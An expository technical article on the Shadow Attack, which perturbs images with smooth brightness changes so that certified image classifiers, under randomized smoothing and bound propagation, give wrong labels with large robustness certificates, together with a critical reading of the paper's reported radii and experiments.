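# Shadow attacks and spoofed robustness certificates on wrongly labelled images

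## What does a robustness certificate say about an image?

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that an image classifier gives the same label to every image within a stated distance of a given image. Researchers developed certificates as a defense against adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered so that a classifier mislabels them while people still see the original content. A certified classifier returns a label and, when it can compute one, a certificate for that label. The proof does not establish that the label is correct, so an attacker can obtain a certificate for a wrongly labelled image. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) demonstrated this in *Breaking certified defenses* with a method they named the Shadow Attack.

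### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers, one for each color value of each pixel. It computes a score for every class on a fixed list and labels the image with the highest-scoring class. Most experiments on certificates use two collections of photographs. CIFAR-10 has small 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet has full-size photographs in 1,000 classes. A CIFAR-10 picture is a list of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colors), which researchers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1.

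Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a barely perceptible change to an image could make a neural network mislabel it. They searched for the change, or perturbation (written δ), that most increased the network's error. The same perturbation could also fool another network trained on different images.

A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributed the weakness to the way small changes to many inputs add up. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the inputs and an attacker may shift each input by at most ε. The attacker does the most damage by shifting every input by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, which moves the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With thousands of inputs, that sum can be large even though nobody would notice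 any single shift. A one-step attack based on this idea raised one network's error rate on a preprocessed version of CIFAR-10 to 87.15%. The network assigned an average probability of 96.6% to its wrong labels, so a network's confidence is poor evidence that its label is right.

A perturbation's size can be measured by its L2 norm, which is the square root of the summed squared changes (ordinary straight-line distance), or by its L-infinity norm, which is the largest single change. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that a perturbation with an L2 norm of 1.0 could change one pixel by 255 brightness steps (the whole range), 100 pixels by 25 steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8. The two norms can rank perturbations differently. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 steps gives an L-infinity norm of 8/255, about 0.031,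 but an L2 norm of about 1.74. Changing a single value from 0 to 255 gives 1 in both norms.

### The statement and the missing label

Many early defenses trained networks to withstand known attacks, and stronger attacks later broke most of them. A failed attack is weak evidence that a network is robust. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) tested the standard attack, projected gradient descent, on an image of a handwritten eight. This attack takes many small steps in the direction that most increases the network's error, while staying within a size limit, here 0.1 per pixel. After 200 steps from each of ten starting points, the worst change it found still left the label at "eight". An exhaustive search then found a change within the same limit that turned the label into "two".

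A certificate replaces the search with a proof about all the changes at once. Write f(x) for the label that the classifier gives to image x, and R for the certified radius, the distance that the certificate covers. The certificate then states:

for every image z with ‖z − x‖ ≤ R, f(z) = f(x).

The bars stand for whichever norm the method handles. Some theorems cover only distances strictly below R, which makes no practical difference. The statement involves the submitted image, the classifier and a distance, but not the true label. It therefore holds even if the classifier calls a picture of a dog a cat, as long as it also calls every neighboring picture a cat.

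Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different label. Papers often describe it as a bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, but Cullen et al. argue that the two descriptions agree only if someone already knows that the label at x is right. They give the example of a classifier that ignores its input and always predicts the same class, assigning it a probability of 0.75. This classifier certifies every image but has low accuracy.

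Much of the technical literature nevertheless includes the true label in its definitions. In *SoK*, a survey by Li, Xie and Li (2020), a verification procedure takes the true label as an input and must not certify an image if any nearby image gets a different label. Gowal and colleagues define robustness in the same way. This is reasonable for a benchmark, where every test image comes with its true label, and it leads to the field's usual score, certified accuracy. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and also certifies to at least r. Someone who runs a classifier on new images doesn't have their true labels, and so can check only the version of the statement without the true label.

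### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing produces certificates in the L2 norm. Lecuyer and colleagues proposed it as a provable defense, and Cohen and colleagues gave it the radius formula now in general use. It starts from an ordinary neural network, the base classifier, and builds a new classifier on top of it, whose label for x is the class that the base classifier most often gives to noisy versions of x. No one can compute those frequencies exactly for a large network, so the certification procedure estimates them:

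1. Make a small number of copies of the image (100 in the original experiments) and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy. Run the base classifier on the copies and note the class with the most votes.
2. Make a larger, fresh set of n noisy copies (100,000 in the original experiments) and count the votes for that class.
3. From the count, compute a lower confidence bound p on the probability that the base classifier gives this class to a noisy copy. The bound may exceed the true probability with a chance of at most α, typically 0.001.
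4. If p is above 0.5, return the class with the certified radius R = σ Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain, which means giving no label at all.

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.90) is about 1.28. The second step uses a fresh batch because a class that wins a small vote may have won partly by luck, and counting the same votes again would inflate its estimated share.

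If σ = 0.5 and the lower bound p is 0.90, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64. With 100,000 copies, the class needs roughly 90,300 votes to reach that bound. With 1,000 copies it needs about 930, because a smaller sample requires a wider safety margin. Near the threshold, this margin can leave the image without a label. A class with 50,400 votes out of 100,000 has a majority, but its lower bound is just under 0.5, so the procedure abstains.

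The formula comes from a worst-case argument. If an attacker shifts the image by δ, its noisy copies shift too, and the base classifier may label some of them differently. Cohen and colleagues showed that, among all base classifiers that give the class a vote share of at least p at x, the worst case is one with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. The class's vote share after the shift is then Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ). In the example above, a shift of 0.5 leaves at least Φ(1.28 − 1), or about 61% of the votes. The guaranteed share falls to one half when ‖δ‖ equals σ Φ⁻¹(p), which is the certified radius. The general form of their theorem also uses an upper bound q on the runner-up's vote share, with R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). Setting q to 1 − p, as the procedure does, gives the shorter formula. They also proved that no larger radius can be certified from the vote shares alone.

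The argument applies to any network design, which is why smoothing could scale to ImageNet when other certified defenses could not. It also applies regardless of why the base classifier votes as it does. The radius depends on σ and on how much the votes agree, so at a given σ, a unanimous vote for a wrong class gives the same radius as a unanimous vote for the right one.

Sampling puts a ceiling on the radius, even where the base classifier would never change its answer. Suppose that all n copies vote for the same class. If the true probability of that vote were p, the chance of such a clean sweep would be pⁿ. The lower bound is the value at which this chance equals α, so p = α^(1/n), and the largest radius that n samples can give is

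R_max = σ Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

With α = 0.001 the formula gives the following ceilings.

| Noisy copies (n) | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.62 | 1.23 | 2.46 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 3.20 |
| 100,000 | 0.95 | 1.91 | 3.81 |

Taking a hundred times as many samples raises the largest certifiable radius by only about 55%. Cohen and colleagues say that a radius of 4σ needs around 100,000 samples, but that figure is rounded, and their formula gives about 218,000. A radius near the maximum means that nearly every noisy copy of the image got the same label.

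More noise raises the largest radius that can be certified but makes images harder to recognize. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5 with σ = 0.25, and the same classifier labelled 67% of the test images correctly when no certificate was required. At radius 3.0, their best setting was σ = 1.0, with 12% certified accuracy and 44% ordinary accuracy. Salman, Yang and colleagues soon raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 to 56% by training the base classifier on adversarial examples (*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*).

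Certification is slow because the network must run once on every noisy copy. One ImageNet picture took 110 seconds on the graphics card that Cohen and colleagues used in 2019. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces part of the sampling with analysis and speeds up certification by nearly a factor of ten. A user who wants only a label can run a faster procedure, which abstains unless the leading class beats the runner-up by a statistically significant number of votes. On ordinary ImageNet pictures with σ = 0.25, it abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can raise that rate by altering images so that the votes split almost evenly.

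An unlucky sample can also, with probability α, yield a radius that the smoothed classifier does not have. *LipNeXt* (2026) treats even a rate below 0.1% as disqualifying for security-critical uses and prefers methods whose guarantees are certain. This error is separate from a wrong label. Drawing more samples gives a more precise estimate of the vote, but the vote can still favor the wrong class.

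### Bound propagation

Bound propagation is a deterministic method that computes limits on how much a network's outputs can change when each input value changes by at most ε, so it gives certificates in the L-infinity norm. The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the score of a rival class. If the margin over every rival stays positive for all such changes, the label cannot change.

If the margin is a plain weighted sum of the inputs, it can fall by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights, as Goodfellow and colleagues calculated. For example, if the margin is 0.5, the sum of absolute weights is 10, and ε = 8/255, the margin can fall by at most 10 × 8/255, or about 0.31. That leaves a margin of at least about 0.19, which is still positive, so the image is certified against this rival.

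Real networks alternate weighted sums with simple nonlinear functions, and interval bound propagation repeats the calculation at every layer. Gowal and colleagues describe the possible values at each layer as a box with a center μ and a half-width r for each number. At the input, μ is the image and every half-width is ε. A layer that multiplies by a matrix W and adds a vector b turns the center into Wμ + b and the half-widths into |W|r, where |W| is W with its minus signs removed. The usual nonlinear function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. It never decreases as its input rises, so applying it to both ends of an interval gives the new interval. For example, a range from −0.2 to 0.6 becomes 0 to 0.6. The last layer gives a range for every score, and subtracting the highest possible rival score from the lowest possible score of the predicted class gives a safe lower limit on the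 margin. The procedure takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

Interval arithmetic is fast, but it ignores how numbers depend on one another. Suppose two neurons both copy an input between 0.4 and 0.6, and an output subtracts one copy from the other. The output is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. These overestimates accumulate over many layers, so the procedure may fail to certify an image even when no small change could alter its label. Li and colleagues call such methods incomplete. Complete methods certify every image whose label is robust to small changes, but the problem they solve is NP-complete, and in practice they do not scale to networks of common size.

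Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, reduced the slack with a method called CROWN-IBP. It first runs interval bound propagation forward to get a range for every neuron, then works backward from the margins. If a ReLU's input range includes zero, the ReLU might or might not set its input to zero, so the method encloses the function between two straight lines. Each margin then has a lower limit that is a weighted sum of the original inputs, and the calculation for a weighted sum applies directly. In the example with two copies, the copies cancel in the backward pass and the bound is exact.

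CROWN-IBP is chiefly a way to train networks. A network trained only to label images tends to have bounds too loose to certify anything, so CROWN-IBP training also penalizes weak lower bounds on the margins. The network adapts to the method that will be used to verify it, and this adaptation can be quite specific. Zhang and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network trained with interval bounds. At ε = 8/255, interval bounds failed to verify a correct label for 73.34% of the images, while CROWN, usually the more precise method, failed for 82.68%. In their main experiments, they therefore shifted gradually from CROWN-style bounds to interval bounds during training, except at the small radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10.

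Their best CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 had a verified error of 66.94%, then a record. Out of every 100 test images, it labelled about 46 correctly and could certify the correct label for 33. At 2/255, the figures were about 72 and 54. Methods have changed since 2019, but according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), interval bound propagation is still at the core of all recent state-of-the-art certified training.

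A bound-propagation certificate either holds or fails at a value of ε the user chooses, while smoothing calculates a radius for each image. If bound propagation fails to certify an image, the network still gives a label, unlike when smoothing abstains, but the label has no proof. To get something like a radius, a user can repeat the test at several values. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026), which uses both CROWN-IBP and smoothing as test cases, tries every step from 0 to 10/255, then 12, 14 and 16/255, and records the largest value at which the certificate still holds. On that grid, the weighted sum above, with its margin of 0.5, would pass at 12/255 and fail at 14/255.

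## How does the Shadow Attack make a large change look natural?

The Shadow Attack starts from a clean image that the certified classifier labels correctly. It searches for a perturbation that keeps the image looking like the original but makes the classifier give it a wrong label, with a large certified radius. Ghiasi and colleagues assume a white-box attacker, who knows the network's design and weights and can calculate how its output responds to a change in any pixel. Unrelated work shares the name, such as *Adversarial Attack by Shadow* (2022), which uses shadows to mislead traffic-sign classifiers.

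The attacker wants a large certified radius, which rules out a small perturbation. If the certificate at the attacked image x + δ has radius R, every image within R of it gets the wrong label. The clean image x gets the right label, so it must be farther than R from x + δ, which makes the perturbation δ larger than R. The attacker therefore needs some way to hide the perturbation other than keeping it small.

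### From a size limit to penalties

The attack modifies projected gradient descent, the standard attack. For a network with weights θ, projected gradient descent tries to solve this problem:

maximize L(θ, x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

L is the loss, a measure of the network's error, and ε is the limit on the size of the change. A small ε keeps the change hard to see, but it also keeps any spoofed radius below ε. A large ε allows a larger radius but also allows conspicuous patterns, because a norm doesn't depend on where in the picture the changes fall.

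Ghiasi and colleagues drop the limit and subtract three penalties from the loss instead:

maximize L(θ, x + δ) − λ_c C(δ) − λ_tv TV(δ) − λ_s Dissim(δ).

The attacker chooses the weights λ_c, λ_tv and λ_s. δ no longer has a fixed size limit, so a larger perturbation improves the objective whenever it raises the loss by more than it raises the weighted penalties.

### What each penalty prevents

TV stands for total variation, which measures how much the perturbation differs between neighboring pixels. The attack adds up the absolute differences between horizontally and vertically adjacent pixels and squares the total. Changing each pixel independently produces speckle, which has a high total variation, while a broad, soft patch of shade has a low one. Without this penalty, nothing in the search would favor shade over speckle.

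A smooth change can still be large. Suppose an attacker adds 0.05 to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. Neighboring pixels change by the same amount, so the total variation of the change is zero. Its L2 norm is 0.05 × √3,072, or about 2.77, which exceeds the largest radius that randomized smoothing can certify with σ = 0.5 and 100,000 noisy copies. Its L-infinity norm is 0.05, or 12.75/255. Adding 0.5 instead would wash out the picture, but the total variation of the change would still be zero.

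The penalty C prevents this. Ghiasi and colleagues describe it as a limit on the change in the mean of each color channel (the red, green or blue values of the image). The formula in their smoothing experiments is slightly different. It takes the average absolute change in each channel, squares the three averages and adds them. If a perturbation brightens the left half of a picture by 0.05 and darkens the right half by 0.05, the channel means stay the same, but the formula gives 3 × 0.05², or 0.0075, just as it does for brightening the whole picture by 0.05. C therefore penalizes the overall size of the change, not only a shift in color balance. For networks certified by bound propagation, Ghiasi and colleagues use the L2 norm of δ as C.

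Dissim measures how much the perturbation differs between the color channels. In the smoothing experiments, it is the L2 norm of the squared differences between each pair of channels. If an attacker raises the red values and lowers the green and blue ones evenly across the picture, the perturbation is perfectly smooth, but the picture turns reddish. Dissim discourages this by favoring changes that are nearly equal in all three channels.

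The following perturbations of a CIFAR-10 image all have an L2 norm of 2.77 and an L-infinity norm of 0.05, so a limit on either norm would allow all of them or none.

| Perturbation | Total variation (before squaring) | C | Dissim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 0.05 to every value | 0 | 0.0075 | 0 |
| Add and subtract 0.05 in a checkerboard of single pixels, the same in every channel | 595 | 0.0075 | 0 |
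| Add 0.05 to red, subtract 0.05 from green and blue | 0 | 0.0075 | 0.45 |

The even brightening increases only C. Of the three changes, only the checkerboard increases total variation, and only the tint increases Dissim. Together, the three terms make the search favor smooth changes in brightness, like a faint shadow or patch of light across the scene.

The penalties also compete with the loss. Vo, Haq and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* that this trade-off between attack strength and appearance makes it harder to find small perturbations that still obtain a certificate. Two Shadow Attack perturbations they show on ImageNet pictures have L2 norms of 13.28 and 12.94. These norms are large compared with any usual certified radius, but each covers many pixel values. Spread evenly over a standard input of 224 by 224 pixels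 in three colors, a norm of 13 would change each value by about 0.034, or 9 of the 255 brightness steps.

### Gray and colored perturbations

The attack has two versions. The one-channel version searches for a single grid of changes, 1,024 numbers for a CIFAR-10 image, and adds it to each of the red, green and blue channels. This makes the perturbation gray and Dissim exactly zero, so the attacker needs no Dissim penalty. The three-channel version searches over all 3,072 values separately and uses the Dissim penalty, with a weight of 0.5 in the smoothing experiments, to keep the changes to the three channels similar.

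Equal changes in the three color channels make pixels lighter or darker and approximately preserve the color balance, though Ghiasi and colleagues describe it as unaltered. For example, adding 0.1 to each channel of a red pixel with values (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) gives (0.9, 0.3, 0.3), which has the same hue but is a little paler.

The three-channel version can reproduce any gray perturbation and many others, but this extra freedom mattered little. Against smoothed classifiers, the three-channel attack succeeded on every validation image for which the classifier did not abstain, and the one-channel attack succeeded on 98.5%. The authors also compared certified radii on 100 random CIFAR-10 images at σ = 0.5 and judged the one-channel attack almost as good. They used it for most of the ablations and for all their attacks on bound propagation because it has fewer numbers to optimize.

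### Choosing a wrong class

The attack is untargeted, which means that any wrong label will do. An ordinary untargeted attack can simply push the image away from its true class. That may not be enough to get a certificate from a smoothed classifier, because the votes of the noisy copies could scatter over several wrong classes and leave none with a majority. Ghiasi and colleagues therefore pick a wrong class ȳ and pull the image toward it:

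maximize −L(θ, x + δ, ȳ) − λ_c C(δ) − λ_tv TV(δ) − λ_s Dissim(δ).

The loss now measures how far the network is from answering ȳ, so it has a minus sign. For smoothing, the loss is an average over noisy copies, and for bound propagation it comes from the procedure that trained the network. The authors run the search once for each wrong class and keep the best result. At 300 steps per class, a CIFAR-10 image takes 2,700 steps. An ImageNet image has 999 wrong classes and would take almost 300,000, so they tried only ten of them, numbers 100, 200, and so on up to 1,000. A fuller search might have found stronger attacks on ImageNet.

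The search trades off the loss against the penalties. The usual loss for steering an image towards a chosen class is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to that class. If adding 0.05 to every value of an image raised that probability from 50% to 60%, the loss would fall by about 0.18. With λ_c = 1.0, the weight in the smoothing experiments, the brightening would add a penalty of only 0.0075. The search would therefore keep the change, even though its L2 norm is 2.77.

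### Ablations

Ghiasi and colleagues ran an ablation, varying one part of the method at a time to see what it contributed. They used the first image from each of the ten classes in the CIFAR-10 validation set, with 30 steps and 50 noisy copies. They tracked the loss, the total variation and C during the search and found that all three settled within ten steps. They ran 300 steps in the main experiments to be safe.

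They then varied the weights on two of the penalties. They raised the Dissim weight from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.5 with the three-channel attack, and the total-variation weight from 0 to 0.30 in steps of 0.03 with the one-channel attack. For each setting they printed the attacked images next to the originals to show how the perturbation changed, and they plotted the value of the penalty. They did not plot the certified radius against either weight, so the ablations do not show how much the penalties weaken the certificate.

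No ablation varied the weight on C, although it was 20 in the ablations and 1.0 in the main attack on smoothing. At 20, the even brightening in the example above would incur a penalty of 0.15 instead of 0.0075. The ablation images may therefore look more natural than the images behind the main results, because the penalty on the overall size of the change was much stronger.

### Earlier semantic attacks

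Researchers already knew that semantic attacks, which make large changes but leave a picture's content intact, could fool a classifier. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, changed only the colors, reasoning that people recognize objects mainly by shape. They described each pixel by its hue (its place on the color wheel), its saturation (how vivid it is) and its value (how bright it is), then shifted the hue and saturation of all pixels by the same amounts and left the value alone. Changing each pixel's color separately would have produced visible noise. The uniform shift also left just two numbers to search over, and they tried up to 1,000 random shifts per image. The accuracy of a standard CIFAR-10 network fell from 93.6% to 5.7%, and more than 14% of the images fooled it on the first try. A network trained to resist small perturbations did hardly better,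 with 8.4% accuracy.

The Shadow Attack does almost the reverse, changing the brightness and mostly preserving the hue. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) describes an attack that is closer to it in using smooth color changes. These changes follow the outlines of objects, whereas most earlier attacks added noise-like patterns.

Rotating and shifting an image can fool a classifier without adding any new color or shading. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about a tenth of the image's width and height. They tried 775 combinations on each image and counted the classifier as wrong if any combination fooled it. Accuracy fell from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet.

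Engstrom and colleagues note that images close in norm look alike, but that images can also look alike when they are far apart. An extreme case is a picture of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide. Moving it sideways by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. For a CIFAR-10-sized picture, that change has an L2 norm of about 55, the largest possible, yet the picture still shows the same stripes.

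Earlier attacks only had to make the classifier assign a wrong label. An image just across the boundary between two classes is enough for that, but nearby images on the other side get a different label, so its certified radius is tiny or the smoothed classifier abstains. Ghiasi and colleagues said they knew of no earlier attack designed to manipulate the certificate.

### Do people find the images natural?

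Ghiasi and colleagues offer only example pictures as evidence that the attacked images look natural. They conclude that their perturbations are often less perceptible than ordinary norm-limited ones, but they did not test this on people. Later authors have nonetheless repeated the claim as fact. For example, *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018, since revised) calls the attacked images "indistinguishable from the original samples".

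Tests of other semantic attacks give reason for caution. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) showed 346 people a mix of real and attacked ImageNet pictures and asked them to rate each one from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). They tested six attacks, including Hosseini and Poovendran's color shift. An attack passed if its average rating came within 0.2 points of the average for real pictures, a margin they based on how much the ratings of real pictures varied in the first three experiments. None of the attacks passed. The color-shifted pictures averaged −1.06, and the real ones averaged 0.92. Even the most convincing attack, which used an image generator, averaged −0.52, against 0.59 for the real pictures it was compared with.

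The Shadow Attack was not among the six attacks tested, and it avoids the strong colors that made some of them easy to notice. However, the network in this study had been hardened against small perturbations, and Fazlija and colleagues suggest that fooling such a network may take more obvious changes. The same could be true of certified networks. Automated quality measures cannot replace human judges, because the attack with the best overall score across a group of these measures was the one whose pictures people rated as the most obviously altered.

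Vo and colleagues ran the only human test of the Shadow Attack itself. They asked online workers to choose between its images and images from GhostCert, an attack the researchers had developed. Most chose GhostCert's, but the comparison included no clean images, so it does not establish whether people would notice that a Shadow Attack image had been altered. Even if people would notice, a spoofed certificate can do harm, because an oddly shaded image can still get a certified wrong label. Noticeable shading matters mainly when a person inspects the images before the classifier's answer takes effect.

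## How does the attack obtain certificates from randomized smoothing, and how large are they?

A smoothed classifier returns a large radius only when its base classifier gives nearly all noisy copies of an image the same label. An attacker who wants a large certificate for a wrong label therefore needs a single perturbation that makes the base classifier give that label to almost every noisy copy. Ghiasi and colleagues search for this perturbation by including the noise in the loss.

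### A loss averaged over noisy copies

At each step the attacker makes m copies of the attacked image, adds independent Gaussian noise ε_i to each copy, and runs the base classifier on all of them. The loss is the average cross-entropy towards the chosen wrong class ȳ:

L(δ) = (1/m) Σ −ln F_ȳ(x + δ + ε_i).

F_ȳ is the probability that the base classifier assigns to ȳ, and the sum runs over the m copies. Each copy has different noise but the same perturbation δ. Gradient descent adjusts δ to lower this loss together with the penalties that keep the change looking natural.

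The certificate depends on the base classifier's votes rather than its probabilities, but a low enough average loss L guarantees the votes. A copy votes for ȳ whenever the classifier gives ȳ a probability above one half on it. A copy that votes for another class therefore has a cross-entropy of at least ln 2, or about 0.69, so the share of such copies is at most L/0.69. An average loss of 0.069 guarantees ȳ at least 90% of the votes, and 0.0069 guarantees at least 99%. At σ = 0.5, those shares give radii of 0.64 and 1.16, ignoring the sampling margin. Certification draws fresh noise, so the guarantee carries over only approximately, and more closely for a larger batch.

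The smoothed classifier runs the network only on noisy copies of the attacked image, so fooling the network on the image itself would achieve little. With σ = 0.5, a noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 picture lies at an L2 distance of about 0.5 × √3,072, or 28, from the picture. Cohen and colleagues point out that in so many dimensions, almost no copies fall near the center. A perturbation that exploits the network's behavior at one point may have no effect 28 units away. A δ tuned to a single noisy copy may also fail, because it may depend on a draw of noise that the certifier will never repeat. Ghiasi and colleagues compare their method to universal perturbations, which fool a network when added to many different images. Here the images are noisy copies of one picture.

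Salman and colleagues had warned against a very similar loss, which averages the logarithms of the network's probabilities over the copies. They argued that this attacks the base classifier instead of the smoothed one, and noted that Cohen and colleagues had found such attacks ineffective. Salman and colleagues' own attack on smoothed classifiers averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm.

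Those attacks pushed an image away from its true class by maximizing the average loss over its copies, which can leave the true class with most of the votes. Suppose the network gives the true class a probability of 0.9 on 90 copies out of 100 and a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ on the other ten. The average loss is 2.4, higher than the 1.6 from a probability of 0.2 on every copy, but the true class still gets 90% of the votes.

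Pulling the image towards a wrong class removes this problem. Cross-entropy cannot fall below zero, so copies that already vote for ȳ cannot make up for copies that do not. If ten copies in 100 give ȳ a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, they add 2.3 to the average loss, but only about 0.1 to the loss that Salman and colleagues prefer. Averaging the logarithms therefore puts more pressure on the last copies that do not vote for ȳ. Changing those votes greatly enlarges the certificate, since going from 90% to 99% of the votes raises the radius by about 80%. Ghiasi and colleagues did not test the two losses against each other, so this advantage remains theoretical.

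### Setup and success rates

Ghiasi and colleagues attacked the smoothed classifiers of Cohen and colleagues at four noise levels on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. They used 400 noisy copies per step and 300 steps per target class. Salman and colleagues had found that using more than 128 copies barely improved their own attack, so 400 is probably ample. For a CIFAR-10 image with nine wrong classes, the attack runs the network about 1.1 million times (400 × 300 × 9), roughly eleven times as often as one certification with 100,000 copies. On ImageNet, where they tried ten target classes, the total is 1.2 million.

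The success rates, 100% for the three-channel attack and 98.5% for the one-channel attack, do not depend on a minimum radius. In the extended version of *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, Vo and colleagues say they follow the Shadow Attack's definition and count as a success every image "not certified as source label". Read literally, that includes images on which the attacked classifier abstains. These rates are therefore better evidence that the attack removes the right label than that it obtains a strong certificate for a wrong one.

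### The certified radii

The mean radii measure the spoofed certificates more directly. The table shows them with standard deviations in brackets, and its last column gives the lower bound on the winning class's vote share that would produce each mean radius.

| Images | σ | Clean images | Attacked images | Matching vote shares (clean, attacked) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 (0.056) | 0.22 (0.005) | 88%, 97% |
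| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 (0.111) | 0.35 (0.062) | 88%, 92% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 (0.234) | 0.65 (0.14) | 83%, 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 (0.556) | 0.85 (0.442) | 78%, 80% |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 (0.109) | 0.31 (0.109) | 88%, 89% |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 (0.217) | 0.38 (0.191) | 89%, 78% |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 (0.519) | 0.64 (0.322) | 85%, 74% |

On CIFAR-10, the attacked images had larger average certified radii than the clean ones at every noise level. The difference was largest at σ = 0.5, where the attacked images averaged 0.65 and the clean ones 0.47. A user who trusted labels more when the radius was larger would, on average, have trusted the wrong labels on attacked images more than the labels on clean ones.

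The ImageNet results are weaker than the paper's text suggests. Ghiasi and colleagues write that attacked images received larger radii on average across the base models and noise levels, but in two of the three ImageNet settings, σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0, the spoofed radii were on average 38% smaller than the clean ones. At σ = 0.25, the spoofed radii were larger by 0.01 on average. Vo and colleagues put the ImageNet sample at 50 images. With a sample of that size, the 0.01 increase is too small to distinguish from chance, while the decreases at the other two noise levels are more than four times their standard errors.

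The restriction to ten target classes may explain part of the shortfall. The penalties may also have weakened the attack, since Ghiasi and colleagues report the same penalty weights for both data sets. Enlarging a soft shadow from 32 by 32 pixels to 224 by 224 multiplies its total variation by 7 and the squared penalty by 49, although the shadow looks the same. Nobody has tested either explanation.

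When Vo and colleagues reran the Shadow Attack on ImageNet, it again weakened at the two higher noise levels, but it did much better on some individual images. In their two printed examples, the clean images had radii of 0.40 and 0.58, and the attacked versions had radii of 1.14 and 1.23. With the 1,000 noisy copies they used, 1.23 is the largest radius they could certify at σ = 0.5.

### Spread, sample counts and excluded images

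On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, the clean and attacked radii overlap considerably even though their means differ by 0.23. If both were normally distributed, rejecting every image with a radius below 0.38 would stop half of the attacked images and about 14% of the clean ones. On CIFAR-10 at the same noise level, a threshold of 0.47 would reject half of the clean images but only about 10% of the attacked ones.

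At σ = 0.12, the attacked CIFAR-10 images had a mean radius of 0.22 and a standard deviation of 0.005, the smallest in the table and oddly low. Almost all of them therefore received the same radius, as would happen if they had all reached the maximum that the number of noisy copies allows. That maximum would be 0.46 with 100,000 copies and 0.22 with about 200. Ghiasi and colleagues do not state how many copies they used for certification. A small sample would fit the results, though the figure could also be a misprint.

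A small sample would also affect the comparison with clean images. At σ = 0.5, the largest radius an image can receive is 0.91 with 200 copies and 1.91 with 100,000. The lower cap makes a clean image with 99.99% of the votes look about as robust as an attacked image with 99%. More copies would probably have raised both means and could have narrowed or widened the gap between them.

It is also unclear whether the results include images that the classifier mislabelled before the attack. Ghiasi and colleagues exclude images on which the classifier abstains but do not mention excluding those it mislabels. The classifier may certify a wrong label for such an image without any perturbation. This matters most at high noise levels, where the classifier mislabels more clean images. Vo and colleagues avoided the problem in their tests by choosing 100 correctly classified images for each model and noise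 level.

### Adversarially trained smoothing

Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked the stronger classifiers of Salman and colleagues, who train against perturbed images. For each training image, they search for the perturbation within an L2 limit that most reduces the smoothed classifier's confidence in the right label, then train the base classifier on noisy copies of the perturbed image. This is meant to make the network's votes robust to the worst small change to an image, not only to random noise.

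The test used CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5 and, to save computation, only 40% of the images from the main experiment. The new training raised the mean certified radius of the clean images from 0.47 to 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.34. The mean radius of the spoofed certificates on attacked images was still 0.65, with a standard deviation of 0.16.

The remaining lead of 0.05 is weak evidence that spoofed certificates are stronger than legitimate ones here, and it is safer to conclude that the two kinds were about equally large. Ghiasi and colleagues do not give the number of images behind their CIFAR-10 averages, but a related histogram used 100. If the main experiment also used 100, this test had 40 images, and the standard error of the difference would be about 0.06, which is larger than the lead.

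Many of the clean images had the maximum radius. Ghiasi and colleagues suggest that this could reflect "excessive invariance", meaning that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore changes that should affect its label. They did not test this. The training also concentrates on perturbations within a fixed L2 limit, and the Shadow Attack has no such limit.

### Why smooth changes may suit this target

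The total-variation penalty restricts the attacker to smooth changes. This could weaken the attack, but it could also direct the search towards changes that networks trained on noise handle poorly. Researchers study such weaknesses by treating a picture as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves vary slowly across the picture, like a soft shadow, and high-frequency waves alternate from pixel to pixel.

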